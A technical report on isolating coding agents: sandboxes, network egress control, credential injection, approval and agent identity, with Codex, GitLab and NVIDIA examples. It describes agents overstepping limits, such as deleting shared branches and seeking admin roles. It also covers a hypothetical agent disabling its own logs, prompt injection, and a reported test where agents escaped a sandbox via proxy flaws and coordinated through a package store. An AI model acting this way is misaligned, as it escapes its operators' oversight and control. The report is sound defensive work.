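# Runtime platforms for delegating software tasks to AI agents: isolation, permissions, policy enforcement and human approval

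## What is delegated, and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and chooses again until it has finished or needs help. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. An agent can search a whole codebase, change many files, run the program and, if given access, release the new version to customers. An organisation that allows this needs a place for the code to run, limits on what the agent can reach, rules on what it may do, and people to approve the riskiest changes in advance.

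### The model, the harness and the loop

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that runs the model in a loop, offers it tools and carries out its actions. A tool call is one of these actions, such as a shell command (an instruction typed at a computer's command line) or a request to another program.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and by then a single request may have led to hundreds of tool calls.

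An agent chooses its steps as it works. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, using each result to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) includes this in its definition of an agent, which it contrasts with a program that follows a fixed script.

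Definitions of the harness differ. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes tools, sandboxes, memory and permission boundaries. Anthropic's 2026 account includes only the instructions and guardrails, and treats tools and the environment as separate parts. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also separates the environment, which it describes as the world in which the task takes place. That separation is worth keeping because an organisation can protect either the harness or the environment. A company's customer database, for example, belongs to the environment, while the code that passes commands to the database belongs to the harness.

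A harness may not control everything it connects to. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. According to Bolin, Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

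### From repository to running service

Software teams keep a program's source files in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. The version everyone relies on is the main branch. To change it, a programmer or an agent first opens another branch, a parallel line of work, and saves edits there without affecting anyone else.

When the work looks finished, its author opens a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main one and holds the change for checks and review. (GitLab, a code-hosting service, calls this a merge request.) Opening it normally triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server fetches the branch, builds the program and runs the automated tests. Colleagues read the edited lines and comment or approve, and someone merges the branch. Deployment then installs the new version on the machines that serve customers, often on a few first.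 Engineers learn how the change behaves in the running service from logs, which record the service's events, and from measurements such as error rates.

Some changes include a database migration, a script that alters the structure of stored data, for example by adding a column to a table of orders. Migrations are harder to undo than changes to the program itself. A team can usually reinstall the previous version of a program in minutes, but if a migration has deleted a column, the data in it is lost unless someone kept a copy.

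The same difference shows up in the agents' own safety features. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can rewind, but Anthropic says this covers only file changes and cannot reverse actions on databases, outside services or deployments. An agent's mistakes therefore get harder to undo as a change moves toward deployment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes reversibility and verifiability (how hard it is to check the result) among the properties that should decide how much authority to hand over.

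Checking an agent's work takes more than confirming that it passes CI. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) describe an order system with two statuses, active and cancelled, where "cancelled" covers both customers who changed their minds and payments that timed out. The team wants to add a third status, expired. In code this is one new value and a few conditions, which agents can quickly add to every component. But the team also has to decide what happens when a successful payment arrives after the order has expired, and find out whether the old records show which cancellations were really timeouts. Two agents may each assume different answers and pass their own tests, and the combined system will still be wrong. Wang and Liu present their wider framework as theory that still needs testing, but this problem will be familiar to anyone who has worked on such a system.

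### Handing over a whole task

A person using line-by-line suggestions reads each edit before it enters the file. When they delegate a task, they write a sentence or two and later receive a result. They may not have read much of what the agent did in between, including commands that leave no trace in the final code.

Vendors have moved their defaults in this direction. According to Anthropic, by late November 2026 current versions of Claude Code started interactive terminal sessions in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a model reviewer checks most actions in the background. The reviewer is a separate model call that approves or blocks an action in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use) themselves.

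The agent also acts with someone's access. Claude Code, running in a developer's terminal, can run any command that the developer could run. That developer may be logged in to the repository, the cloud provider and a database or two, and may have gathered those logins over years for unrelated jobs. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, not only a division of work. An agent that inherits a developer's logins gets the authority as soon as the session starts, without anyone having to decide who is responsible for the outcome. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and tentatively suggests a blend of the two.

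The payments example, an invented task, shows how much can follow from a short request. An online shop's payments service sends each charge to a card processor and waits for a reply. If the reply takes too long, the service stops waiting (a timeout) and the customer sees an error. An engineer asks an agent to stop the timeouts.

The agent reads the service's logs and finds that many requests fail on the first attempt. It edits the retry code, which controls whether and when a failed request is sent again. To run the tests, it installs a dependency (software written by others) from a public registry. A request can time out even after the processor has taken the money, so a retry could charge the customer twice. To prevent this, the agent adds a migration that gives every payment a unique identifier, which the service can use to detect repeats. Finally, it deploys the new version.

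A competent engineer might have taken those steps, but the request didn't mention them. In response to one sentence about timeouts, the agent read production records, ran a stranger's code, altered the structure of a financial database and changed a live service.

### Four causes of harmful actions

The threat model in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

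An overeager action is a step taken to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorised. When a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic reports another case in which the agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Such actions are hard to detect because they look like ordinary problem-solving. In the payments example, deploying would be overeager if the engineer had expected a pull request to read.

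An agent makes an honest mistake when it has its facts wrong, for example when it treats a shared resource as a test copy or somebody else's branch as its own. Suppose the agent in the payments example ran its migration on the live database. That would be an honest mistake if it believed the database was a test copy, but overeager if it knew the database was live and went ahead to save time. The command and the damage would be the same in both cases, so the command log alone is often not enough to determine the cause.

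In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Coding agents read a lot of text written by outsiders, including documentation, web pages and error reports. Even the payments logs could contain injected text if they record what customers type into a form.

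The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which in the threat model's standard case pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent tidying a service's logging settings might switch off the record of its own actions so that nobody can correct it later. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents during security tests and called its models' conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no goals beyond the assigned task. This is a broader use of the word than the threat model's standard case, since recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task is closer to overeager action than to pursuit of a hidden goal.

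The list leaves out harm that the user asks for, whether maliciously or carelessly. Anthropic's account of containment includes it, dividing risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. A check that compares an action with the user's request won't catch this kind of harm, because the harmful action matches the request.

A platform can prevent harm without knowing its cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, an agent cannot leak it from there, whether by mistake, because of a prompt injection or by scheming. The cause matters more for checks that depend on judgement, because an overeager deletion looks much less suspicious to a reviewer than an instruction to post passwords to an unknown address.

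### Isolation, permission, policy and approval

People use these four words loosely, and products add to the confusion. Each control addresses a different question, so an action can pass one and fail another, as the migration in the payments example shows.

| Control | The question it settles | How the migration can pass this control and fail another |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | What can the process technically do? | The sandbox allows a connection to the live database, but the agent's account may only read from it. Permission fails. |
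| Permission | What may this identity do? | The account may alter tables, but the company forbids structural changes during its busiest sales week. Policy fails. |
| Policy | Is this action acceptable now? | The sales week is over and the rules accept the migration on condition that the database's owner agrees. Nobody has asked the owner. Approval fails. |
| Approval | Who must agree first? | The owner has agreed, but the agent is working in a sandbox that has no business reaching live systems. Isolation fails. |

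A failure in the table stops the migration only if some component blocks it. A handbook rule to "ask the owner" restrains an agent no more than any other text it reads.

Isolation and permissions are the easiest pair to confuse, since both can produce an "access denied" error. Isolation limits what a running process can reach, whatever identity it uses. A permission belongs to an identity and applies wherever that identity is used. For example, a database that accepts a password will usually accept it from any machine that can connect. An agent taken out of its sandbox therefore keeps the same account rights, and reducing those rights does not protect the files on the developer's laptop.

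Product vocabulary also causes confusion. Claude Code has "permission rules" that allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. This report classes those rules as policy, because they control whether a proposed action runs and grant no permissions to an identity in the database or the cloud account. A University of Vermont guide updated in August 2026 distinguishes them from the sandbox by where each is enforced. Claude Code checks its rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of what the command does. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* adds that the limits also apply to every process that a shell command starts.

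An action that passes one control can also be mistaken for a safe one. In a case Anthropic describes, an agent sent a user's files to an attacker's account through a web address on the approved list. The isolation worked as specified, but no sensible policy would have allowed the transfer.

The number of approvals doesn't show whether the right people have agreed to a change. Wang and Liu distinguish the right to approve a change in a repository from the authority to accept the risk that remains after the checks. Two engineers on the payments team might both read the migration carefully and approve it. But if the finance department depends on the affected table for its accounts and has the final say over changes to it, the company still needs that department's agreement.

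## Isolation of processes and files

Isolation is a limit that the operating system or the hardware enforces beneath the agent's process, and it holds whatever the model decides to do. It does not depend on the company asking the right people, as approval does, or on somebody having written rules that fit the case, as policy does.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, usually enforces the limit. A program has to make a system call to have the kernel open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can first check the call against the sandbox's rules. A process's limits also apply to the processes it starts, so if the payments agent's tests launch a database tool, the tool runs under the same limits as the tests.

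An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change files outside this folder", does not itself block those changes. The model can break it by misjudging where the folder ends or by following a prompt injection.

A command blocklist is sturdier, because the harness checks it in ordinary code. But the harness can only compare the text of a command with the list. If the list forbids the delete command and the agent runs a test suite that deletes old files during set-up, the files are still deleted, because the test command isn't on the list. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which sets out advice from the company's AI Red Team (specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses), explains that once a command has started another process, the harness can neither observe nor control that process. NVIDIA expects operating-system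 limits to make command lists redundant, except as a backstop if the sandbox is misconfigured.

Willison (2026) similarly writes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that the model reviewers in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well but, unlike a sandbox, depend on a model judging each action correctly. He considers this difference especially important for people who use smaller, cheaper models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

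A limit can look like isolation without being enforced. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes an example from OpenAI. The first Windows prototype restricted file writes through the operating system. Blocking network traffic the same way required administrator rights, which the team didn't want to request. Instead, the prototype changed the settings that common tools read, so that Git and package installers would fail when they tried to connect. Wiesen calls this "advisory" because a program that ignored the settings could still connect, and some harmless programs would have done so. The redesigned version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still listed both versions as options, so a company that relies on the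 network block has to check which one it is running.

Even a properly enforced limit covers only the commands that run under it. According to Anthropic, as of May 2026, Claude Code commands that could not run in the sandbox went through the ordinary permission rules and prompts instead. Users could also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. These exceptions let incompatible tools work, but they leave policy or approval as the only protection for those commands.

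### What each sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer the agent's commands can use. The lightest kind runs commands directly on the host, with its real files, installed tools and kernel, but restricts what they can do.

On macOS, this kind of sandbox uses Seatbelt, a system feature that checks a process's operations against a profile of what it may do. Linux has several tools that developers can combine. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, in which some folders are missing or read-only. Landlock restricts which file paths a process can access. Seccomp filters system calls and can cut off networking by blocking the calls that open connections. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found Landlock and seccomp in the Linux version of Codex. By June 2026, OpenAI listed bubblewrap and seccomp as the default.

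File rules often overlap, so the order in which they are applied matters. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (2026) explains that Codex on Linux applies the broadest rule first and the narrowest last, which lets narrower rules override broader ones. A user can therefore make a repository writable, block access to a secrets folder inside it, and still allow reading from a public-keys folder inside the secrets folder.

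Windows has no ready equivalent, according to Wiesen, who considered three candidates. AppContainer suits apps that can declare in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may run any tool a developer would. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so the agent would work apart from the developer's actual files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it. OpenAI could have used integrity labels to mark the workspace as low-trust, but then any other low-trust program on the computer could have written to it too. The company built its own sandbox instead, which adds a second check to every write. The account running the command must have access to the file, and so must at least one identity on a short list that includes one created for the sandbox.

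A fault in an operating-system sandbox exposes the developer's own machine. A rule that is too loose can let the agent's commands reach real files. If a kernel flaw lets a process escape its restrictions, no other barrier protects what the developer has on the computer.

A container packages a program with its own files, libraries and tools. Commands inside it normally cannot reach the host's files unless someone shares a folder with the container. However, they still make system calls to the host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share, so a single kernel flaw can expose the host and every container on it. A careless setting that gives a container administrative rights over the host can do the same.

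Containers can also interfere with the lighter kind of sandbox. OpenAI warns that Docker, a widely used container system, may block the kernel features that the Codex sandbox needs on Linux. In that case, it advises users to configure the container to provide the isolation and run Codex inside it with Codex's own sandbox turned off. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this only for repositories the user trusts.

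A user-space kernel adds a layer between the container and the host. The best-known is gVisor, an open-source system from Google. It runs as an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and does most of the kernel's work itself, making only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor takes over a process with few rights and generally needs another flaw to reach the host. Because gVisor has to reproduce the behaviour of Linux, tools that rely on unusual kernel features may fail. Builds that open thousands of small files also tend to run more slowly.

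A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features isolate it from the host. A command that exploits a flaw in that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the machine, to get out. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, so it starts faster and exposes less code to attack. Amazon developed Firecracker to run microVMs for its cloud services. Individual developers can use microVMs too. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) packages a coding agent for Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in a microVM with their approval prompts switched off. A program on the host supplies the credentials, so the agent never has them.

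| Sandbox | Start-up cost | Tool compatibility | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Very low. Each command starts as an ordinary process. | High. Commands use the tools already on the computer, unless a rule blocks something they need. | One kernel flaw or loose rule exposes the user's machine. |
| Container | Low, once the packaged files are on the machine. | Good for tools that someone has put in the container. Tools on the host are missing. | One kernel flaw exposes the host and its other containers. |
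| User-space kernel | Slightly above a container. | Most Linux tools work. A few fail, and heavy file access is slower. | An attacker usually needs one flaw in the added kernel and another in the host. |
| MicroVM | Higher, because a whole kernel has to start. | Very good for tools installed inside. Tools on the host are missing. | An attacker must break out through the virtual-machine software. |

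The ranking assumes that someone has configured each sandbox sensibly. A microVM doesn't protect what the user shares with it. If it has write access to the project folder, the agent can delete the project as easily as in a lighter sandbox. Network access is also a separate setting. E2B, which rents out hosted sandboxes, says its sandboxes keep an agent away from the customer's own computer but can reach the open internet by default.

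Start-up time also depends on more than the isolation layer. A new sandbox needs a copy of the repository and its dependencies, and fetching both can take a long time, as Cloudflare notes in promoting its own container sandboxes. A company can keep sandboxes running between sessions, but then it pays for idle machines, so Cloudflare puts idle sandboxes to sleep and is adding saved snapshots. In the cloud version of Codex, the average time to connect to an environment fell from 2.54 to 1.52 seconds, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*. Those figures appear to come from OpenAI, and they don't separate the sandbox's start-up time from the other steps.

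The harness can run inside the sandbox with the commands or stay outside and send them in. Willison explored both and chose the second. With the agent outside, its commands cannot alter the agent or its immediate surroundings, and the boundary is easier to audit. His tools run the commands in a small Linux system that can access only the folders the user makes available to it. This protects the host only if every tool runs its commands through that system, and his simplest example starts the agent with its built-in tools switched off. *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents makes the same separation. Credentials stay out of the container where model-written code runs, and if that container is lost, the agent can continue from its last checkpoint in a new one.

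### The Codex defaults and their price

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains why Codex restricts commands in the existing environment on developers' laptops instead of using a container or a virtual machine. Developers customize their laptops and change them constantly, so reproducing their set-up in a container takes effort. Some workflows also need tools that run on the host. The sandbox's default settings for a Git repository are likewise meant to avoid disrupting ordinary work, but each has a drawback.

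Codex can write to files in the workspace, normally the repository the user has opened, so it does not need permission for every edit. But it can also damage any ordinary file there, including work the user has not yet committed to version control.

Inside the workspace, Codex keeps the `.git` and `.codex` directories, and everything beneath them, read-only. `.git` contains the repository's history and its hooks, which are commands that Git runs automatically at certain moments. `.codex` contains settings for Codex itself. If the agent could write to these directories, it could change what runs later or loosen its own limits. By June 2026, the protection also covered `.agents`, another directory of agent settings. Making a commit (a saved set of changes) requires writing to `.git`, so the agent cannot commit without going outside the default limits.

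Read access is much broader. Codex can read almost anything the user can, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across the computer. OpenAI acknowledges that this may include sensitive files, such as those containing API keys (passwords that programs use). A user can use a profile to block Codex from reading chosen files or folders, but has to know where the sensitive ones are.

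Network access is off, so commands cannot upload what they have read or download dependencies. The cloud version of Codex partly solves the download problem by installing dependencies in a set-up phase with network access, then running the agent offline by default.

Broad read access is tolerable largely because the network is off. A command that reads an API key cannot send it to an outside server. A developer who turns on the network so that the payments agent can fetch one library loses that protection. According to OpenAI's June documentation, commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the developer also restricts where they may connect.

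With the defaults, the payments agent could edit the retry code and write the migration script without interrupting anyone. It would need approval, or the engineer would have to change the profile, before it could download the dependency, connect to a database on another machine or deploy the service. The defaults would therefore have blocked most of the unexpected steps in that example, including the harmless download as well as the risky deployment.

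### NVIDIA's controls and the problem of configuration files

NVIDIA's Red Team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more. The mandatory controls limit network traffic, forbid writes outside the workspace, and forbid writes to configuration files anywhere. The recommended ones include a separate kernel and two more limits on files and processes. The rest are to approve each exception individually, keep secrets away from the agent, and clear out old sandboxes before code and secrets build up in them.

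The Codex defaults match this list only in part:

| File or kernel control | NVIDIA's rating | Codex's default on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Yes, though the user can approve exceptions |
| Block writes to configuration files | Mandatory | Partly. It protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, but a project may contain settings for other tools. |
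| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | No, though users can block chosen paths |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | No. The sandbox covers the commands that Codex runs. |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | No. Commands use the host's kernel. |

The ratings come from the Red Team's experience with prompt injection, which NVIDIA treats as the main threat. NVIDIA leaves users to deal with inaccurate AI output. An organisation more worried about accidental errors might rank the controls differently, because a separate kernel does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong file in a shared folder.

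NVIDIA would let users approve some writes outside the workspace. But it wants a company-wide ban, which no user can override, on writes to sensitive locations such as the start-up files that a terminal runs automatically.

Its rule on configuration files also applies inside the workspace. Unlike most files in a repository, configuration files can take effect before anyone builds or runs the program. Some contain commands that a coding tool runs, often outside the sandbox, when it starts or when a particular event occurs. Others, such as `CLAUDE.md`, contain instructions that the agent reads in later sessions. Local settings may also list the commands that the agent is allowed or forbidden to run.

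An agent that edits these files can therefore change how it, or another agent, works next time. If someone commits the edit, it reaches everyone who copies the repository. Given these risks, NVIDIA says that no approval prompt should be able to authorise such a change, because people who see many prompts get used to clicking yes. The user would have to edit the file by hand. This prevents agents from making these edits for developers, who may well want help with setting up their tools.

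### Failing open and failing closed

A sandbox can't protect anything if it doesn't start. When a control breaks, it "fails open" if the work continues without it and "fails closed" if the work stops. GitLab's agent platform is an example of how much this choice can matter.

GitLab runs its agents' tasks, called flows, on the machines that run a project's CI jobs (runners). It wraps each flow in Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, an operating-system sandbox. The flow can write only to its working directory and the temporary folder, and it cannot read the directory that normally holds the user's SSH keys. It can connect only to a few fixed destinations and the domains that administrators have approved.

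The sandbox works only if the session runs on a runner, the container includes the sandbox software, and the job has permission to create the kernel features that separate one process's view of files and users from another's. If any of these was missing, the flow ran without the sandbox, and the administrator's network rules no longer applied. GitLab put a warning in the job log, but the flow could still finish its task and produce a good pull request, so people would have had little reason to open the log.

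GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting that makes such a job fail. The sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8, several releases before this setting existed. The setting is off by default. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and individual projects cannot override it. Administrators of self-managed GitLab instances have the same option. Because the setting fails closed, a team with an unsuitable runner cannot use its agents until someone fixes the runner.

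Even with the new setting, GitLab cannot guarantee complete isolation for projects that use their own container or set-up script. GitLab checks whether the sandbox program is present in the job, but these projects can choose where the program comes from. Without the setting, a flow in a custom container that lacks the program can access the container's whole file system and any domain the runner can reach.

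The set-up script needs particular care because, according to GitLab, it runs before the sandbox starts and can read every variable in the flow's environment, including an access token belonging to the user who started the flow. Anyone who can change the script can influence what runs in a colleague's environment. GitLab reads the configuration file only from the default branch, so an agent's edit on another branch has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab also recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the file.

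A sandbox setting is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is running. GitLab's guide suggests checking with a test flow that prints evidence of which limits apply to it. Codex has a command that runs any chosen program in its sandbox so that the user can see what the sandbox blocks.

### When a trusted program acts on the agent's file

An agent can affect things outside a working sandbox without ever leaving it. The agent writes a file in the workspace, as the rules allow, and a program that the developer trusts later loads the file outside the sandbox and acts on it. The file's contents can then affect anything that program can reach, which may be everything the developer can reach. OpenAI acknowledges that this can happen with Codex, and that the developer may not notice the changed file when checking the agent's work.

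Technically, the sandbox did not fail. It limited the agent's processes, and a different process did the damage. But the agent could still affect things outside the folder, because the sandbox only controls what the agent's commands can reach while they run. The files those commands leave behind can have effects long afterwards.

Programs outside a sandbox should treat whatever comes out of it as untrusted input. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because the two sides are not equally trusted. Here the boundary is in the workspace, between the agent that writes a file and the next program that acts on it. A microVM that shares the workspace folder with the host has the same problem, however well it protects the kernel.

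Making configuration files read-only protects only the files that somebody thought to include. NVIDIA's recommendation to sandbox the whole editor offers broader protection because it also restricts the program that picks up the file. Developers can also give the agent a separate copy of the project and bring back only the changes they have checked. Both remedies remove some of the convenience that led OpenAI to work in the developer's existing environment.

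OpenAI responds by adding other layers of defence, relying on training and alignment to make the model use its access as the user intended. This may well prevent many harmful writes, but it depends on the model's judgement, which a sandbox is supposed to make unnecessary. The payments team would be safer building and running the agent's branch somewhere other than a laptop logged in to the live database, even if the agent itself never had that login.

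## Network access, credentials and identity

An agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox, through the services it can reach from inside. Suppose the payments agent can read production logs and connect to any website. It could send customers' details to an outside server, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection. If it finds a database password in an old settings file, it can log in and run the same commands as anyone else with that password.

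Agents can find passwords in environment variables as well as in files. These variables are named settings in which developers often keep passwords for their programs. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, its agents on a developer's machine can read almost all of the session's environment variables. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a malicious package that looked for a coding agent already installed on the victim's computer and used it to search for credentials. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in telling such stories, but developers routinely give their agents this kind of access.

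### Egress control

Egress control restricts the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. It usually blocks all traffic by default. The operating system lets sandboxed processes reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. A tool that ignores its proxy settings then fails to connect, whereas in OpenAI's first Windows prototype it could have connected directly.

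When a command tries to open a connection, the proxy compares the destination's domain name with its lists. It refuses denied domains and connects to allowed ones. If a domain is on neither list, the proxy can refuse it or hold the request and ask a person. The lists can overlap, for example when a company allows a whole site but denies one part of it. That exception works only if the denial takes precedence. GitLab includes precedence among the rules that are easy to get wrong, and recommends testing what a list does in practice.

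In May 2026, OpenAI published part of the configuration it uses for its own developers. The network settings in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) are short:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | On | The proxy checks Codex's connections. |
| Allowed domains | Microsoft's login service and OpenAI's own domains | Codex can connect without asking. |
| Denied domains | Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text | Codex cannot connect. |
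| Local connections | Allowed | Codex can use a test server on the same machine. |
| Web search | Cached only | Codex reads copies of pages that OpenAI has stored. |

Any other domain needs approval, and developers cannot override these settings. The published list of allowed domains includes no package registry, so under these settings the payments agent would need approval to download its library.

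The search setting protects against leaks through web addresses. An agent following injected instructions could put private data in the address of a live page, and fetching that page would send the data to the page's server. Requests for stored copies go to OpenAI instead, but a copy can still contain a prompt injection written by the page's author.

A person asked to approve an unfamiliar domain may have little information to base the decision on. NVIDIA's *Approve network requests* describes how NemoClaw, the company's agent sandbox, blocks the connection and shows the operator the destination and the program that tried to contact it. NemoClaw also shows the request type and the path (the part of the address after the domain) when they are available. Most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can normally see the domain but not the path or contents. The operator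 may therefore have to approve a whole site to allow one download.

The company may not have written all of its network rules. On Docker's agent platform, a kit (a package that sets up a particular agent) can include rules that apply automatically to sandboxes created with it. Docker's *Network policies* describes these rules as read-only and separate from the policies that users choose. Reading a kit's rules carefully is as important as reading one's own.

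### Network for set-up, none for the agent

Some platforms avoid most of these decisions by leaving the network on during set-up and turning it off while the agent works, as the cloud version of Codex does by default. If the agent then reads an injected instruction to send a file to a stranger, the commands it runs can't use the network to do so.

The set-up phase needs its own protection because many packages run installation scripts, which have network access during this phase. If the user's access tokens are also present, as they are in GitLab's set-up phase, a malicious package could steal them before the agent starts work. A company can reduce the risk by fixing the exact version of each package and keeping secrets out of the set-up. It can also prepare the environment in advance. For example, GitLab offers a hardened container image that needs no connection to the outside internet while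 the agent's task runs.

Two phases suit tasks whose requirements are known at the start, but the payments agent identifies another library to use only after reading the logs. With the network closed, it could add the library to the project's dependency list and stop. Someone could then check the addition before a second run installs it. This takes longer than downloading the library mid-task, but the team can consider whether it is necessary.

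Information can still leave with the finished work when the agent has no network access. If the agent copies a customer's details into a test file and the platform then publishes the branch, the details are published too. The harness also has to send what the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. A "no network" setting applies to the commands the agent runs, so a company with secret data still has to decide whether the model's provider may see it.

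### What an allowed service can reach

GitLab argues that lists of allowed domains give agents more access than they appear to (Abeles, *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, 2026). It bases this on an OpenAI security test in which a group of agents escaped from their sandbox. The sandbox had no internet connection and allowed access to a single service, a package proxy that fetched software from public registries. The agents found two previously unknown flaws in the proxy, one that let them use its internet connection and another that let them turn read-only access into administrator access. According to Abeles, they compromised the proxy within roughly half an hour.

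Data can also leave through an allowed service that is working as intended. In the case Anthropic described, the files went to an attacker's account on an approved domain. Measures that protect against a service being taken over may not prevent this kind of misuse, and vice versa.

Approving fewer hosts is worthwhile because it leaves fewer services to attack, but it would not have helped in the OpenAI test, where only one host was approved. Abeles suggests also limiting which parts of an approved service a program can reach. A program that only downloads packages does not need the proxy's administration pages or the part that renews access tokens. Blocking those would have stopped the agents from becoming administrators the way they did. The other flaw was in fetching, which is the proxy's purpose, so Abeles would also allow the proxy to connect only to the registries it serves. An agent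 that took over the proxy could then reach only those registries.

A read-only mirror of approved packages goes further. A separate process adds new packages, so the mirror itself needs no internet connection, and an agent that took it over would gain no route out. The team has to wait whenever it needs a package that nobody has copied yet. Blocking uploads matters too, because in the OpenAI test one agent left a note for the others in a shared internal package store, and the agents then used the store to pass on the flaws they had found.

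Neither remedy prevents the use of an attacker's account on a service that the company needs. To prevent that, the proxy has to check which account each request uses and allow only requests that use the company's own. It must decrypt the traffic to do this, so the sandbox has to be configured to trust the proxy's certificate, and some tools don't work with that setup. OpenAI applies a related check when Codex logs in, by requiring the company's own ChatGPT workspace. But another program in the sandbox could presumably still contact an OpenAI domain with a different account unless something else blocked it.

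Abeles also recommends monitoring the proxy, because ordinary package traffic is so repetitive that anything unusual should stand out. Monitoring alone would have given OpenAI's staff only about half an hour to notice and respond, so it makes more sense alongside his advice to protect internal services as if they were open to the internet whenever untrusted code can reach them. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) similarly recommends that sensitive services check who is making a request, even when it comes from a trusted development environment.

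GitLab's argument applies to its own product. Its sandbox always allows four destinations, including the company's GitLab server. That server can start CI jobs, which may have much broader network access than the agent. The agent needs the server to deliver its work, so removing it from the list isn't practical. Instead, the company has to limit what the agent may ask the server to do, which depends on the agent's credentials.

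### Using a credential without holding it

Credential injection lets an agent use a password or key that never enters the sandbox. A proxy outside adds the secret to approved requests. If the payments agent wants to read the production logs, the request takes this path:

1. The agent runs a command that asks the log service for recent errors. The request contains no password.
2. The proxy intercepts the request and checks that the agent may contact the log service.
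3. The proxy takes the credential from a secret store and adds it to the request's headers, the lines of information that accompany a web request.
4. The log service checks the credential and returns the errors.
5. The proxy passes the reply to the agent.

In Cloudflare's version, the developer writes a short rule for each destination. In the published example, the rule takes a request to an internal code repository, copies its headers, sets the access token and forwards the request. This would replace any token the agent had put in that header. It partly solves the problem of outside accounts, since requests that carry the company's token should end up in the company's account. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a design for companies whose employees generate software by describing it, uses the same component to block destinations or reroute traffic.

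Injection makes a credential hard to steal but does little to prevent its misuse. If the injected password permits deleting tables, the agent can still delete them. A stricter proxy can check the operation as well as the destination, for example by allowing requests to read logs but refusing requests to erase them. Replies can also leak the secret to the agent if a service repeats the request's headers in an error message.

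The proxy must also restrict each secret to its approved destinations. PCQuest reports that a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, patched on 30 November 2026, could expose credentials after a change to a third-party kit. A platform must therefore recheck authorisations when the agent's configuration changes.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A service that receives a credential treats the caller as the credential's owner. An organisation can give an agent the user's identity, an account that several agents share, or its own identity to use when acting for a named user.

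| Identity | Whom the service's log names | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | The user | Whatever the user can do |
| Shared service account | The account, but not the person who asked | Whatever the account can do, for anyone who can instruct the agent |
| Separate identity acting for a named user | Both the agent and the user | Only what both may do, if the service checks both |

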